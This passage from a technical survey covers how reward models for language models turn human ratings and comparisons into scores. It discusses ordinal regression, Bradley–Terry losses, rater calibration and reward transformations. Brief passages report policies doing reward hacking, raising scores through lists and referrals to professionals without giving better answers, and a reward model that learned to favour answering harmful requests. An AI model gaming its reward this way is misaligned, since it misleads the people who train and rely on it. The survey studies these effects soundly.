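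One method averaged the available answers and pulled the result towards a typical distribution. The other was a neural network that could learn each worker's habits. On a two-point scale, the network needed about 17 workers to match the average of 18. It needed 44% fewer workers than averaging on a five-point scale and 54% fewer on an 11-point scale. The network can learn that a mildly negative answer from someone who usually gives low scores predicts positive answers from others, but binary answers don't show how negative that person was.

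Kagrecha and colleagues also tried two losses closer to those used for reward models, and the saving on a five-point scale fell to 29%. Training the network also requires collecting the answers it learns to predict. In their example, having 20 people rate each of 10,000 items takes 200,000 ratings, and the network reduces this to 160,000.

The researchers didn't train a reward model. They assume that equally good summaries of human opinion lead to equally good reward models, which is plausible but untested here. They also made the coarse scales by merging recorded answers, so the study measures lost detail, not how people behave when a form offers fewer options. The method requires the same people to rate many items, and most preference datasets don't record enough of each person's ratings.

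### Ratings and comparisons of the same responses

Regression and Bradley–Terry reward models usually learn from different datasets, which makes the two methods hard to compare. In HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues had both ratings and graded comparisons of the same responses, and trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on each.

They tried three Bradley–Terry losses. The plain one ignores the grade. The other two use a number $m$, which is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better":

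$$L_{\text{margin}} = -\log\sigma(s^+ - s^- - m), \qquad L_{\text{scaled}} = -m\log\sigma(s^+ - s^-)$$

Here $s^+$ and $s^-$ are the scores of the chosen and rejected responses. With the margin loss, a "much better" pair with a score gap of 4 has the same loss as a "slightly better" pair with a gap of 2. The scaled loss gives a "much better" pair three times the weight of a "slightly better" pair.

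| Training method | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness | 93.0 |
| Regression on all five attributes | 92.4 |
| Bradley–Terry, plain | 91.5 |
| Bradley–Terry, margin | 91.5 |
| Bradley–Terry, scaled | 92.7 |
| Regression on helpfulness, then scaled Bradley–Terry | 93.7 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the choice between ratings and comparisons matters little, provided the loss uses the strength of preference. This seems right for accuracy. With 2,985 tasks, a score of 93% has a standard error of about half a percentage point, so the best regression model and the best Bradley–Terry model trained from scratch are about equal. Training on both ratings and comparisons did slightly better than either alone, which they attribute to the two kinds of labels containing different information.

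Regression, which treats the steps between HelpSteer2's ratings as equal, did as well as a method that never uses the ratings. This doesn't show that the spacing is harmless, because regression learns the right order from evenly and unevenly spaced ratings alike and so could have scored 93.0 in both cases. The scaled loss also assumes equal steps, because it numbers the grades 1, 2 and 3. Suppose raters favour one response in 80% of comparisons of a certain kind. If all the labels are "slightly better", the learned gap is 1.39. If the majority's labels are "much better" and the minority's are still "slightly better", the gap is 2.48. This second figure depends on the numbers chosen for the grades.

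Reward models with similar accuracy can produce scores in very different ranges. The regression model's scores mostly stay between 0 and 4, like the ratings. Wang and colleagues' best reward model, which extends the combined training by extrapolating the network's weights, reached 94.1 on RewardBench with scores from −33.5 to 2.7. The difference would be harmless if one set of scores were a stretched version of the other, but accuracy can't show whether this is the case.

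HelpSteer2 has both helpfulness ratings and graded preferences for the same pairs of responses, so it could be used to check directly whether the steps on the rating scale are equal. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between the difference in two responses' helpfulness ratings and the graded preference between them, but moderately uneven steps could also produce a correlation that high. A better test would compare pairs rated 0 and 1 with pairs rated 3 and 4. Both are one step apart, so if the steps are equal, raters should choose each of "slightly better", "better" and "much better" as often for one group as for the other. If they choose "better" more often for the lower pairs, the bottom step is probably wider. The same people rated the responses before comparing them, so some may have worked out the comparison by subtracting one rating from the other. Having new raters make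 the comparisons would prevent this.

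## Reward models that estimate the spacing or correct for the rater

Developers usually choose a number for each grade of a comparison and build it into the training loss, but few check how far apart the grades really are. Newer methods use the labels to estimate these distances, or adjust for how each rater uses the scale.

### Losses with a built-in spacing

For Llama 2, Meta tried margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for its four grades. Wang and colleagues used a scaled loss with weights of 3, 2 and 1 for HelpSteer2's comparisons. Soft labels replace each grade with a probability that the chosen response is better, such as 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 or 0.65, for use in the same loss that Liu and colleagues use for graded labels. Afsharrad and colleagues object that none of these numbers comes from a model of how people assign grades, and that developers have to choose them again whenever the grades change.

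To see what each choice assumes, suppose a share $q$ of raters prefer the same response and everyone uses the same grade. The loss is then lowest at a score gap $\Delta$ that satisfies

$$\text{margin } m:\quad q\,\sigma(m-\Delta) = (1-q)\,\sigma(m+\Delta)$$

$$\text{scaled}:\quad \Delta = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

$$\text{soft label } p:\quad \Delta = \log\frac{\bar p}{1-\bar p}, \qquad \bar p = qp + (1-q)(1-p)$$

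With 80% of raters on one side, the three losses give these gaps:

| Grade | Margin | Scaled | Soft label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 4.10 | 1.39 | 1.21 |
| Better | 3.11 | 1.39 | 0.90 |
| Slightly better | 2.15 | 1.39 | 0.62 |
| Negligibly better | 1.39 | not used | 0.36 |

A developer who uses the margin loss assumes the grades are nearly evenly spaced, since each grade adds between 0.8 and 1 to the reward gap between the two responses. The scaled loss gives every grade the same gap, because multiplying all of a pair's labels by the same weight doesn't move the minimum of the loss. The weights matter only when the labels favoring one response are stronger than those favoring the other, or when the network can't fit every pair and fits the heavily weighted ones more closely.

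Soft labels also give nearly equal steps in this example. But if all raters agree, the gaps become 0.62, 1.10, 1.73 and 2.94, and the step between the last two is two and a half times the step between the first two. The margin and scaled losses have no minimum in that case, so the gap keeps growing as long as training continues.

### Learning the thresholds from graded comparisons

Afsharrad and colleagues apply ordinal regression, which treats the distances between grades as unknowns. Their model is the rater model from the first section with logistic noise, applied to the score gap $\Delta$ between two responses. HelpSteer2's seven levels need six thresholds. In the symmetric version, these are $\tau_1 < \tau_2 < \tau_3$ and their mirror images below zero, so "better" requires an equally large gap in either direction. The probability of grade $k$ in favour of the first response is

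$$P(k) = \sigma(\Delta - \tau_k) - \sigma(\Delta - \tau_{k+1})$$

where the last term is zero for the top grade. A tie has probability $\sigma(\Delta+\tau_1) - \sigma(\Delta-\tau_1)$.

For example, suppose the thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 3, and the first response scores 2 higher than the second. The probability that the rater's grade is "better" or stronger is $\sigma(0.5) = 0.622$, and the probability of "much better" is $\sigma(-1) = 0.269$. The difference, 0.353, is the probability of exactly "better". The full set is:

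| Grade for the first response | Probability |
|---|---|
| Much better | 26.9% |
| Better | 35.4% |
| Slightly better | 19.5% |
| Tie | 10.7% |
| Slightly worse | 4.7% |
| Worse | 2.3% |
| Much worse | 0.7% |

The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the grade the rater gave. For "better", the loss here is 1.04, and it would be lowest at a gap of 2.25, halfway between the thresholds on either side of that grade. A label of "better" therefore pulls the gap toward 2.25, whereas a Bradley–Terry label always increases it. Training adjusts the thresholds and the network together.

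Graded labels also make large gaps easier to measure. With the thresholds above, increasing the gap from 4 to 6 raises the share of "much better" labels from 73% to 95%, but raises the share of binary labels that favour the better response only from 98.2% to 99.8%.

Afsharrad and colleagues also test an all-threshold loss, which treats each threshold as a separate yes-or-no question:

$$L_{\text{AT}} = -\sum_{j} \log\sigma\big(\nu_j(\Delta - \tau_j)\big)$$

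The sum runs over all six thresholds. The sign $\nu_j$ is 1 if the rater's grade lies above threshold $j$ and −1 if it lies below. In the example, the loss is 1.10 for a label of "better" and 5.60 for "slightly worse", because the latter label puts the gap on the wrong side of three thresholds. If raters follow the logistic model, both losses lead to the same thresholds with unlimited data.

The paper's printed formula for this loss mistakenly assigns positive grades to the interval one step too low, so "slightly better" has the same loss as a tie, while "slightly worse" does not. If the experiments used this formula, the error may have hurt the all-threshold results.

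### Why the thresholds need a penalty

The thresholds and scores can grow together without limit. In the example, the gap of 2 lies between thresholds of 1.5 and 3, and the loss is 1.04. Doubling every score and threshold lowers the loss to 0.49, and multiplying them by ten lowers it to 0.007. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that this always happens if every gap in the training data lies between the right thresholds. The noise in the formula has a fixed size, so larger scores and thresholds together imply more consistent raters. A network with billions of parameters can memorise its training labels, and the best fit then implies that raters are perfectly consistent.

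They prevent this by adding $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared thresholds to the loss. Training was unstable with $\lambda$ below 0.1, and values above 10 constrained the thresholds too much. At 0.1, the thresholds moved in sudden jumps between stable periods, and the team discarded checkpoints saved during a jump. The penalty is largest for the outer thresholds, so it may change their relative spacing as well as the overall scale. If so, the distances between thresholds in the trained model partly reflect the choice of $\lambda$.

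The experiments don't establish how unevenly spaced the grades used by HelpSteer's raters are, although they produced the numbers needed to work it out. Afsharrad and colleagues plot the thresholds during training, but they discuss only whether and when the thresholds settle, noting that the inner ones do so before the outer ones. They don't compare the step from "slightly better" to "better" with the step from "better" to "much better", which would be the most direct check on margins of 1, 2 and 3.

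### Results against the fixed numbers

The team trained three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer2 and on HelpSteer3, and tested them on RewardBench and RM-Bench. Averaged over the six combinations of model and dataset, the accuracies were:

| Training method | RM-Bench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 62.8% | 75.4% |
| Scaled | 62.0% | 76.8% |
| Soft label | 59.9% | 73.8% |
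| Ordinal regression, symmetric | 63.8% | 78.5% |
| Ordinal regression, asymmetric | 60.1% | 75.1% |
| All-threshold | 60.7% | 75.3% |

Symmetric ordinal regression had the best average and won 7 of the 12 individual comparisons. It beat the best fixed-number method by 1.0 points on RM-Bench and 1.7 on RewardBench. These leads are small for experiments with a single random seed, especially since accuracy in the team's noise tests varied by nearly four points with no clear pattern.

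The asymmetric results also suggest that chance or unstable training had a large effect. The asymmetric version can represent everything the symmetric one can and adds only three thresholds, yet it did about 3.5 points worse. Afsharrad and colleagues take this as evidence that human preferences are symmetric. That may be true, but three extra parameters can hardly cause serious overfitting in a network with billions of parameters and nearly 9,000 training pairs.

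Afsharrad and colleagues also measured the average score gap in pairs that the reward model put in the wrong order. It was 3.83 for a plain Bradley–Terry model and 0.50 for ordinal regression, and they conclude that the ordinal model makes much less severe errors. But the penalty on the thresholds keeps all of the ordinal model's scores small, and dividing every Bradley–Terry score by eight would reduce its average gap to about the same size. A fair comparison would first put both sets of scores on the same scale. The number of errors, which fell from 433 to 282, doesn't depend on the scale.

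They also checked how well each model predicted the grades of 448 new pairs. To get grades from the fixed-number models, they froze the scores and then fitted thresholds to them.

| Method | Average error, in levels | Exact | Within one level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled, thresholds fitted afterwards | 2.67 | 10.9% | 37.1% |
| Margin, thresholds fitted afterwards | 2.18 | 16.1% | 48.7% |
| Soft label, thresholds fitted afterwards | 1.73 | 12.9% | 47.8% |
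| Symmetric ordinal regression | 1.06 | 29.7% | 72.5% |

This is the best evidence that ordinal regression learns something about the strength of preferences. It is weaker evidence that fitting thresholds after training can't work, because the team fitted them on pairs the reward model had already trained on for five epochs. The gaps on those pairs were probably larger and cleaner than on new pairs. For the margin model, the average error was 0.99 on the training pairs and 2.18 on the new ones. Fitting the thresholds on pairs the reward model had never seen would be a fairer test. If it worked, developers could estimate the spacing for a reward model they already have.

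### Equal spacing can return in the final score

Ordinal regression also works for absolute ratings. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on the messages users sent after a chatbot answered them. Another language model sorted these messages into five levels: rejection, error correction, neutral, positive engagement and explicit satisfaction. The team dropped most of the neutral messages, reclassified some as positive, and numbered the other four levels 1 to 4. That left about 186,000 examples.

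Peng and colleagues chose ordinal regression because it doesn't assume equal intervals. Their loss has the same form as the all-threshold loss, with one yes-or-no question for each step of the scale. But they then calculate the reward as

$$R(x) = 1 + \sum_{k=1}^{3} P(y > k \mid x)$$

where $y$ is the level of the user's feedback. This is the expected level, which is also what a regression reward model would learn from the numbers 1 to 4.

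If the four levels are unevenly spaced, the reward is too. Removing the neutral level makes this more likely, because the step from error correction to positive engagement now covers everything in between but still counts as one step. In the earlier example, the guess would still outscore the cautious answer. A model that predicts each probability from one underlying score and a set of thresholds could avoid this by using the underlying score as the reward.

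The project also shows that a few systematic errors can do a lot of damage. Users often complained when the chatbot rightly refused a harmful request. The team found and corrected 572 such labels, about 0.3% of the data. In tests where refusing was right, the 4-billion-parameter reward model preferred the refusal 28.5% of the time without the corrections and 90.4% with them. On harmless requests, where answering was right, it preferred the answer 97.0% of the time without the corrections and 72.0% with them. The uncorrected model had evidently learned to favour answering almost regardless of the request. No set of thresholds would fix this, because the errors depended on the kind of response.

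*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) takes a different route to the same final step. Its Ordinal Probabilistic Reward Model is a language model that assigns a probability to each rating from 1 to 9, but it learns from comparisons instead of ratings. The probability that response A beats response B is the probability that A's rating is higher:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sum_{i=2}^{9} p_A(i) \sum_{j=1}^{i-1} p_B(j)$$

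This formula uses only the order of the nine ratings. Replacing them with any other nine increasing numbers would leave the training loss unchanged, so the comparisons provide no information about the distance between adjacent ratings. But the final score is the probability-weighted average of the ratings, which treats these distances as equal.

Suppose the model is certain that one response deserves a 5, and gives another an equal chance of a 2 or a 9. The second response ranks higher because its average score is 5.5. If the distance from 5 to 9 were half as large as the digits imply, the 9 would be worth 7 and the second response would average only 4.5. The training data could not show which spacing is right.

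On the same 32-billion-parameter network, the method was 1.1 to 2.1 points more accurate than the Bradley–Terry loss on every benchmark. When the team used the most probable rating instead of averaging, performance fell by 8.7% to 17.5%, mainly because many responses then tied. Using only the most probable rating bins the scores again, whereas averaging keeps the model's uncertainty, which breaks ties in the same way that noise does in human ratings.

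To connect the ratings to absolute quality, the team added labels of "bad", "normal" and "good" and trained the model to rate bad responses 1 to 3, normal ones 4 to 6 and good ones 7 to 9. On role-playing conversations, this raised the average of four accuracy measures from 68.1 to 70.2, while a Bradley–Terry model with margins reached 67.9. With the labels, a score of 8 means that a response is good, even without another response to compare it with. But the developer again chooses the spacing, by assigning three ratings to each label.

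### Fitting a scale to each rater

All these methods use one set of thresholds for everyone. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, fits a separate scale to each rater instead. The starting point is an ordinary reward model trained on everyone's preferences. Its score $s$ then predicts the rating that person $j$ will give:

$$r_j = a_j s + b_j + \text{noise}$$

The offset $b_j$ is higher for generous raters, and the slope $a_j$ is larger for those who spread their ratings widely.

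A few ratings give only a rough estimate of these numbers, so Raj moves each person's estimate toward the group average, a technique called shrinkage. The weight on the person's own estimate is

$$\omega = \frac{B}{B + W/n}$$

where $B$ is the variance of the true values between people, $W$ is the variance of the noise in one rating, and $n$ is the number of ratings. In PRISM, with its scale of 1 to 100, $B$ is about 116 for the offset and $W$ about 552. Someone with 6 ratings therefore gets a weight of 0.56, and someone with 30 gets 0.86. If both appear to be 20 points more generous than average, the method treats the first as 11 points more generous and the second as 17.

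Raj tested the method on 1,394 PRISM participants by predicting ratings held out from fitting. The typical error (root mean squared error) was 25.52 points with one offset and slope for everyone, 23.73 with separate values and no shrinkage, and 23.33 with shrinkage, which is 8.58% lower than with one offset and slope. Predictions improved for 72% of the participants and got worse for 28%. With only about three ratings per person, the method did worse than treating everyone alike, and Raj advises waiting until each person has given at least five.

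Most of the gain came from correcting the offset, which reduced the error by 7.46% on its own. Correcting only the slope reduced it by 0.74%. The gain from the offset appeared even when Raj shuffled the reward model's scores, because a person's average rating helps predict their next one. So the result mainly shows that some people give higher ratings than others.

PRISM can't fully separate generous raters from raters who received good answers, because each participant wrote their own prompts. When Raj held out whole conversations for testing, the gain fell to 5.88%, which suggests that some of the offset came from the conversation rather than the person. PluriHarms is better suited to this question because all 100 annotators rated the same 150 prompts. The error there fell by 9.66%, so people do differ in how they use the scale even when they see the same items.

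The correction changes the predicted size of the difference between two responses but not which one a person is predicted to prefer, because a positive slope and an offset keep the scores in the same order. Accuracy on pairs was 68.34% with and without the correction.

Like z-scoring, however, a shift and a stretch can't make an uneven scale even, because they leave the relative size of the gaps unchanged. The even scale rates outputs of quality −1, 0 and 1 as 2, 3 and 4. The best possible shift and stretch of the uneven scale's ratings toward those values gives 2.28, 2.65 and 4.07, so the second gap is still nearly four times the first.

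Raj found a related limit on MultiPref, a dataset of comparisons on a five-point scale. A formula that had predicted the gain to within 0.2 points on four other datasets predicted a gain of 17.96% on MultiPref, but the actual gain was 0.47%. Raj's explanation is that five ordered categories violate the method's assumption that ratings are normally distributed.

Estimating each person's thresholds would correct a curved scale, and shrinkage could keep the estimates stable. A five-point scale has four thresholds, so estimating them would take more ratings from each person than estimating two numbers. This method also requires knowing who gave each rating. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that preference data doesn't reliably include that information, and HelpSteer2's public version doesn't identify its raters.

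### Rubrics as tests with easy and hard questions

Some developers have a language model check each output against a list of criteria, and use the total points as the reward. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, treat such a list like an exam. Each criterion has a difficulty $b$ and a discrimination $a$, which determines how sharply the chance of passing rises with the output's quality $u$:

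$$P(\text{pass}) = \Phi\big(a(u-b)\big)$$

The expected number of criteria passed is the sum of these probabilities. If all criteria discriminate equally well, this sum is the average-rating formula with difficulties in place of thresholds. With four criteria of difficulty −1.5, 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 and a discrimination of 2, outputs of quality −1, 0 and 1 would pass an average of 0.84, 1.18 and 2.50 criteria, which are the earlier uneven scores minus one. A rubric in which few criteria are of middling difficulty therefore has the same defect as a rating scale with a wide middle category.

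Yazdani and colleagues train a network to predict each criterion's difficulty and discrimination from its text. The reward is the quality estimate that best explains which criteria an output passed and failed, given a normal prior on quality. In tests on four datasets, a model trained on this reward satisfied 1.7 percentage points more of the criteria than one trained on total points, with one training run per method. On hard criteria in medicine and science, the gain was 2.8 to 5.6 points. The method assumes that all criteria measure the same quality, which may not hold for a rubric that mixes accuracy with tone.

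### What the ratings can't settle

Every method that estimates thresholds assumes a shape for the noise. The earlier table of ratings for outputs A and B shows how much this matters. Suppose that the noise follows not the normal distribution but the Gumbel distribution, which has a longer tail on one side. The same ratings then give different category widths:

| Assumed noise | Output | Category 2 | Category 3 | Category 4 |
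|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | A | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Normal | B | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Gumbel | A | 0.83 | 0.53 | 1.39 |
| Gumbel | B | 1.16 | 0.76 | 2.01 |

Categories 2 and 4 are equally wide under normal noise, but category 4 is about 70% wider than category 2 under Gumbel noise. The widths estimated from the two outputs match under normal noise, while under Gumbel noise B's are all about 1.4 times A's. This mismatch seems to count against the Gumbel assumption, but it would also arise if raters were 1.4 times as noisy about A. A model with Gumbel noise and that difference reproduces every percentage in the original table to within one percentage point. Distinguishing it from the model with normal noise would take thousands of ratings of each output.

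Comparing ordered logit with ordered probit is a poor check because both assume symmetric noise. Categories 2 and 4 are just over twice as wide as category 3 under logistic noise and exactly twice as wide under normal noise.

The choice between normal and logistic noise can matter more for rubrics, where it affects the order of outputs. With logistic noise and equal discrimination, two outputs that pass the same number of criteria always get the same score. Yazdani and colleagues found that with normal noise and the same difficulties, 83% of such pairs in their medical data and 39% in the science data got different scores.

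Comparisons depend less on the shape of the noise. If people's evaluations of both outputs have the same noise, the noise in the difference is symmetric, even if the original noise was lopsided. If the noise is also the same for every pair, two pairs that split raters in the same proportion must have the same gap between their outputs, whatever the noise's shape. Researchers could use such pairs to build an evenly spaced scale without assuming a logistic or normal curve. But the noise isn't the same for every pair when some pairs include Xing's subtly misleading answers, whose faults hurried raters overlook.

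Raters also differ in how noisy they are. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, multiply the reward gap by a factor that depends on information about the rater, such as age or expertise:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(c(\text{rater})\,[s(y_1)-s(y_2)]\big)$$

A careful rater has a large $c$, and someone who tends to prefer the worse response has a negative one. Doubling every $c$ and halving every reward gap leaves the probabilities unchanged, as does reversing the sign of both. Some part of $c$ must therefore be known in advance. An error in its overall scale would only rescale all the rewards, which is harmless, but an error in its sign would reverse the ranking.

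If careless and careful raters judge different kinds of pairs, a near-even split could mean either a small gap between the responses or inattentive raters. The three researchers assume that a rater's characteristics are independent of the responses they compare. That holds if the developer assigns pairs at random, but not in PRISM, where people choose their own topics, or in HelpSteer3, which used two annotation companies.

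## What happens to policies trained on the resulting rewards

To find out whether better spacing leads to a better policy, researchers have to compare policies trained on rewards with different spacing. Several teams have done this, and their results seem to conflict. Some policies improved when the reward contained more information about the strength of preferences, and others improved when it contained less.

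### Same order, different spacing

The most direct test applies a monotone transformation to the scores of one reward model before training starts, so that only their spacing changes. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, used the transformation

$$u = \log\sigma(s - s_{\text{ref}})$$

where $s$ is a Bradley–Terry score and $s_{\text{ref}}$ is the score of a reference response to the same prompt that counts as good enough. Far below the reference, $u$ rises almost as fast as $s$. At the reference it rises half as fast, and far above it hardly rises at all. Suppose one response beats the reference in 99% of comparisons and another beats it in 99.9%. With the raw scores and a penalty strength of 1, training multiplies the odds of the second response against the first by about 10. With the transformed scores, it multiplies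 them by about 1.01.

The team fitted small reward models to Anthropic's comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. They then used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to train a small PaLM 2 language model, varying the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. For helpfulness, the reference score was the estimated 85th percentile of the original model's scores on that prompt. For harmlessness, it was the score of a stock refusal. Two larger models judged the results. At every distance from the original model, policies trained on the transformed scores won more often than policies trained on the raw ones. Multiplying the raw scores by a constant can't explain this, because the team compared policies at equal distances.

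Policies trained on the raw scores also did more reward hacking, which means they raised their scores without giving better answers. They wrote more answers as lists and more often told people to see a doctor, therapist or lawyer, because the reward models scored such answers highly.

So spacing affects the policy, but this doesn't show that the raw spacing misrepresented what people wanted. Flattening the top of the scale also helps if the reward model's highest scores are its least reliable. The tests may have favoured the transformation, since they counted wins and ignored margins. In one test, a helpful response counted as a win if it beat the 85th percentile of the original model's responses, the point where the transformation starts to flatten the scale.

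If the raw scores were exactly right, this transformation would distort the spacing. In the earlier example of the cautious answer and the guess, if scores equal latent qualities and the reference is 0, the guess averages 0. After the transformation, however, even a cautious answer of quality −0.2 would get a higher average reward than the guess. The uneven rating scale caused the opposite error, rewarding guessing too much.

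Wang, Nagpal and colleagues also tested each half of the transformation separately. Subtracting the reference score alone changed nothing, as the theory predicts for a constant shared by all responses to a prompt. Applying the logarithm without subtracting the reference score did worse than using the raw scores. Bradley–Terry training leaves an arbitrary offset in each prompt's scores. This offset doesn't affect the spacing between raw scores, but it does affect the spacing after a nonlinear transformation.

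*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) reports similar results for other curves. Under PPO, lowering the ceiling on the reward reduced reward hacking, much as a stronger penalty did. S-shaped curves centred on the original model's rewards gave higher win rates than uncentred ones. A curve shifted to the right, so that it rose slowly at first and then abruptly, gave low win rates early on and reward hacking later. All these curves preserve the order of the rewards, at least below the ceiling.

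### Spacing for a particular use

The best spacing between rewards also depends on how the developer will use the policy. *InfAlign* (2024) first replaces each response's score with the share of the original model's responses to the same prompt that score lower. This removes the spacing the reward model learned, because any transformation that preserves the order of the scores would give the same shares. The developer then transforms the shares to set a new spacing suited to the intended use.

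Leaving the shares as they are, or taking their logarithm, works best for a policy that will give one answer per prompt. A different curve works better if the developer will sample four answers and keep the best, and another works better if the developer cares about the worst of four. The logarithm also beat the unchanged shares in the worst-of-four case, which makes sense because it penalises very bad answers more heavily. Even a perfect measurement of how people space the rating scale would therefore not determine which reward to train on.

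The choice of curve also matters when a developer adds up several rewards. Suppose one response beats the reference 90% of the time on helpfulness and 90% on harmlessness, while another beats it 45% and 99% of the time. Their raw Bradley–Terry scores both total 4.39, but their transformed scores total −0.21 and −0.81, so the more balanced response ranks higher. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues found that adding transformed scores improved best-of-n selection as well as training. The transformation couldn't have changed the best-of-n choice with a single reward, so the improvement in best-of-n selection came from how the two scores combined. Adding the transformed scores assumes that people judge helpfulness and harmlessness independently once they have seen the response.

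### Asking people what an improvement is worth

In the experiments above, the developers chose the spacing, whereas Whitfill and Slocum tried to estimate it from people's judgments. They hired five labellers, a mix of students and freelancers, to judge more than 25,000 pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena and Anthropic's data. The labellers picked the better response and entered the most they would pay to get it instead of the worse one, though they didn't have to pay. In one example, a labeller would pay 6.34 to get a full answer about data structures instead of a spreadsheet error message. In another, a slightly more formal explanation of the term "nuclear family" was worth only 0.13 more than the alternative. According to the labellers, giving an amount took 6 to 10% longer than only choosing the better response.

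To use these amounts, Whitfill and Slocum changed DPO, which treats $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ as the reward of a response, where $\pi$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are its probabilities under the new and the original model. Their version, cardinal DPO or CDPO, trains the gap between two such rewards toward the stated payment $w$:

$$L = \big(s(y_2) - s(y_1) - w\big)^2, \qquad s(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

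In the first of three experiments, two models differed on only three prompts, so labellers could say which model they preferred overall. Each method was used to mix the two models, based only on judgements of single prompts. In 401 trials, CDPO gave more weight to the preferred model 90.3% of the time, compared with 83.3% for DPO. The methods disagreed in 48 trials, and CDPO was right in 91.7% of those. This is the cleanest evidence in the paper because it directly tests a trade-off between prompts, which binary choices can't resolve.

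The second experiment treated an existing reward model's scores as the true rewards. CDPO reached an average true reward 50% higher than DPO's, and did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after 14,000. But CDPO received the exact reward gap for every pair, so this result is an upper limit on what real payments could achieve.

In the third experiment, Whitfill and Slocum trained Mistral-7B on the real payments:

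| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks the preferred response higher | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance according to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Same, differences of substance only | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, differences of style only | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The pattern fits the theory, since CDPO gains on substance and loses on style. But both methods ranked the preferred response higher only about half the time, which is no better than chance. The results also depended heavily on $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.01$, the first row becomes 50% for DPO and 65% for CDPO, and at $\beta = 0.25$ it is 34% for both, well below chance. CDPO's lead on Arena-Hard amounts to about ten wins in 500 prompts. The two methods scored within half a point of each other on three tests of knowledge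 and reasoning.

Whitfill and Slocum also found that CDPO's reward gaps predicted payments on new pairs with 56% less squared error than DPO's, and took this as a sign that the payments contain information that binary choices lack. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because if DPO's gaps had the same spread as the payments but no relation to them, a model that always predicted a gap of zero would have half the squared error of DPO.

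### Objections to money as a scale

Payments have no categories, so they avoid the thresholds that distort ratings, although people still tend to round. However, Whitfill and Slocum assume utility is linear in money, so an improvement worth $5 is exactly five times as good as one worth $1. They also divide each labeller's amounts by the standard deviation of those amounts to put everyone on the same scale. This keeps richer labellers from having more influence, but it also erases the difference between someone who cares a lot about most errors and someone who hardly minds them.

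The payments were hypothetical, and people may name larger sums when they don't have to pay. Whitfill and Slocum cite earlier research that found real and stated payments to be fairly similar. If everyone overstated by the same factor, the scale would stretch evenly, which is harmless. If people exaggerate more for serious errors than for small ones, the spacing of the scale is distorted again.

Labellers may also report what an answer is worth to them personally, so they could put a low value on avoiding a dangerous medical error that would hurt only a stranger. Their judgements are noisy too. Labellers agreed about 67% of the time on a small set that several people labelled. Only one person judged each pair in the training data, so the model can average out this noise only by learning from similar pairs.

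### Inferring strength from how people answer

*ResponseRank* ranks preferences by strength, using clues that annotation already produces, such as how quickly someone answered or how many annotators agreed. A fast answer often means a clear preference, but some people are faster than others, so the method compares answers only within a group, such as those of one annotator. It then trains the reward model to give larger score gaps to the stronger preferences in each group.

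Suppose the clue suggests that the first of two preferences is stronger. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of drawing the comparisons in that order, with a fixed gap of 0 added at the end:

$$L = -\log\frac{e^{\Delta_1}}{e^{\Delta_1}+e^{\Delta_2}+1} - \log\frac{e^{\Delta_2}}{e^{\Delta_2}+1}$$

If the score gaps $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ are 1.7 and 0.5, the loss is 0.87. If the gaps are swapped, it is 1.76. The Bradley–Terry loss would be 0.64 in both cases because it does not depend on which preference is stronger. With only one comparison in a group, the two losses are identical.

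The team proposes the Pearson distance correlation to check whether a reward model recovers distances as well as order. It correlates the true and learned sizes of the differences in quality across many pairs of outputs. A value of 1 means the relative distances are right, and 0 means the model has learned nothing about them. For the outputs of quality −1, 0 and 1, the regression scores from the uneven scale give about 0.70, although they rank every pair correctly. The measure needs the true qualities, so researchers can calculate it exactly only in simulations. In simulations with response times, ResponseRank needed 61 to 83% as much data as Bradley–Terry to reach the same results.

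On real language data, the results depended mostly on which clue to preference strength was used. The team trained 30 reward models per method on MultiPref, where four annotators judged each pair. Ranking comparisons by annotator agreement raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 3.0 points over Bradley–Terry. Using stated strength ("slight" or "clear") added 0.6 points, which could be chance. Response time did poorly, perhaps because the annotators also had to rate several qualities and justify their choices, which took time unrelated to how clear the preference was.

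Agreement is expensive to measure because several people must judge the same pair. The Bradley–Terry baseline didn't use it. A model trained with Liu and colleagues' loss on the share of annotators who favoured each response would have had the same information, so the 3.0-point difference may come more from the extra information than from the ranking method.

The team trained policies only for three simulated robots and a driving task, and compared their true returns. The policies generally improved, but the differences were often within the margin of error. The team did not train a language model on the rewards.

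### Training on ranks alone

Other researchers discard the spacing instead of trying to measure it. In *GOPO*, Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026) argue that reward models trained on comparisons are better at ordering responses than at measuring the gaps between them. Their method replaces the normalised rewards in GRPO with values based on rank, evenly spaced from 2 for the best response in the group to −2 for the worst.

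For outputs of quality −1, 0 and 1, the rank-based rewards are −2, 0 and 2, whatever the rating scale's thresholds. Using ranks also removes the advantage that the uneven scale gave to guessing. In a group of two cautious answers, one right guess and one wrong guess, both strategies now average zero. But ranks impose even spacing as much as a regression reward model does. If the qualities are −1, 0.9 and 1, the middle output still gets 0, although it is nearly as good as the best.

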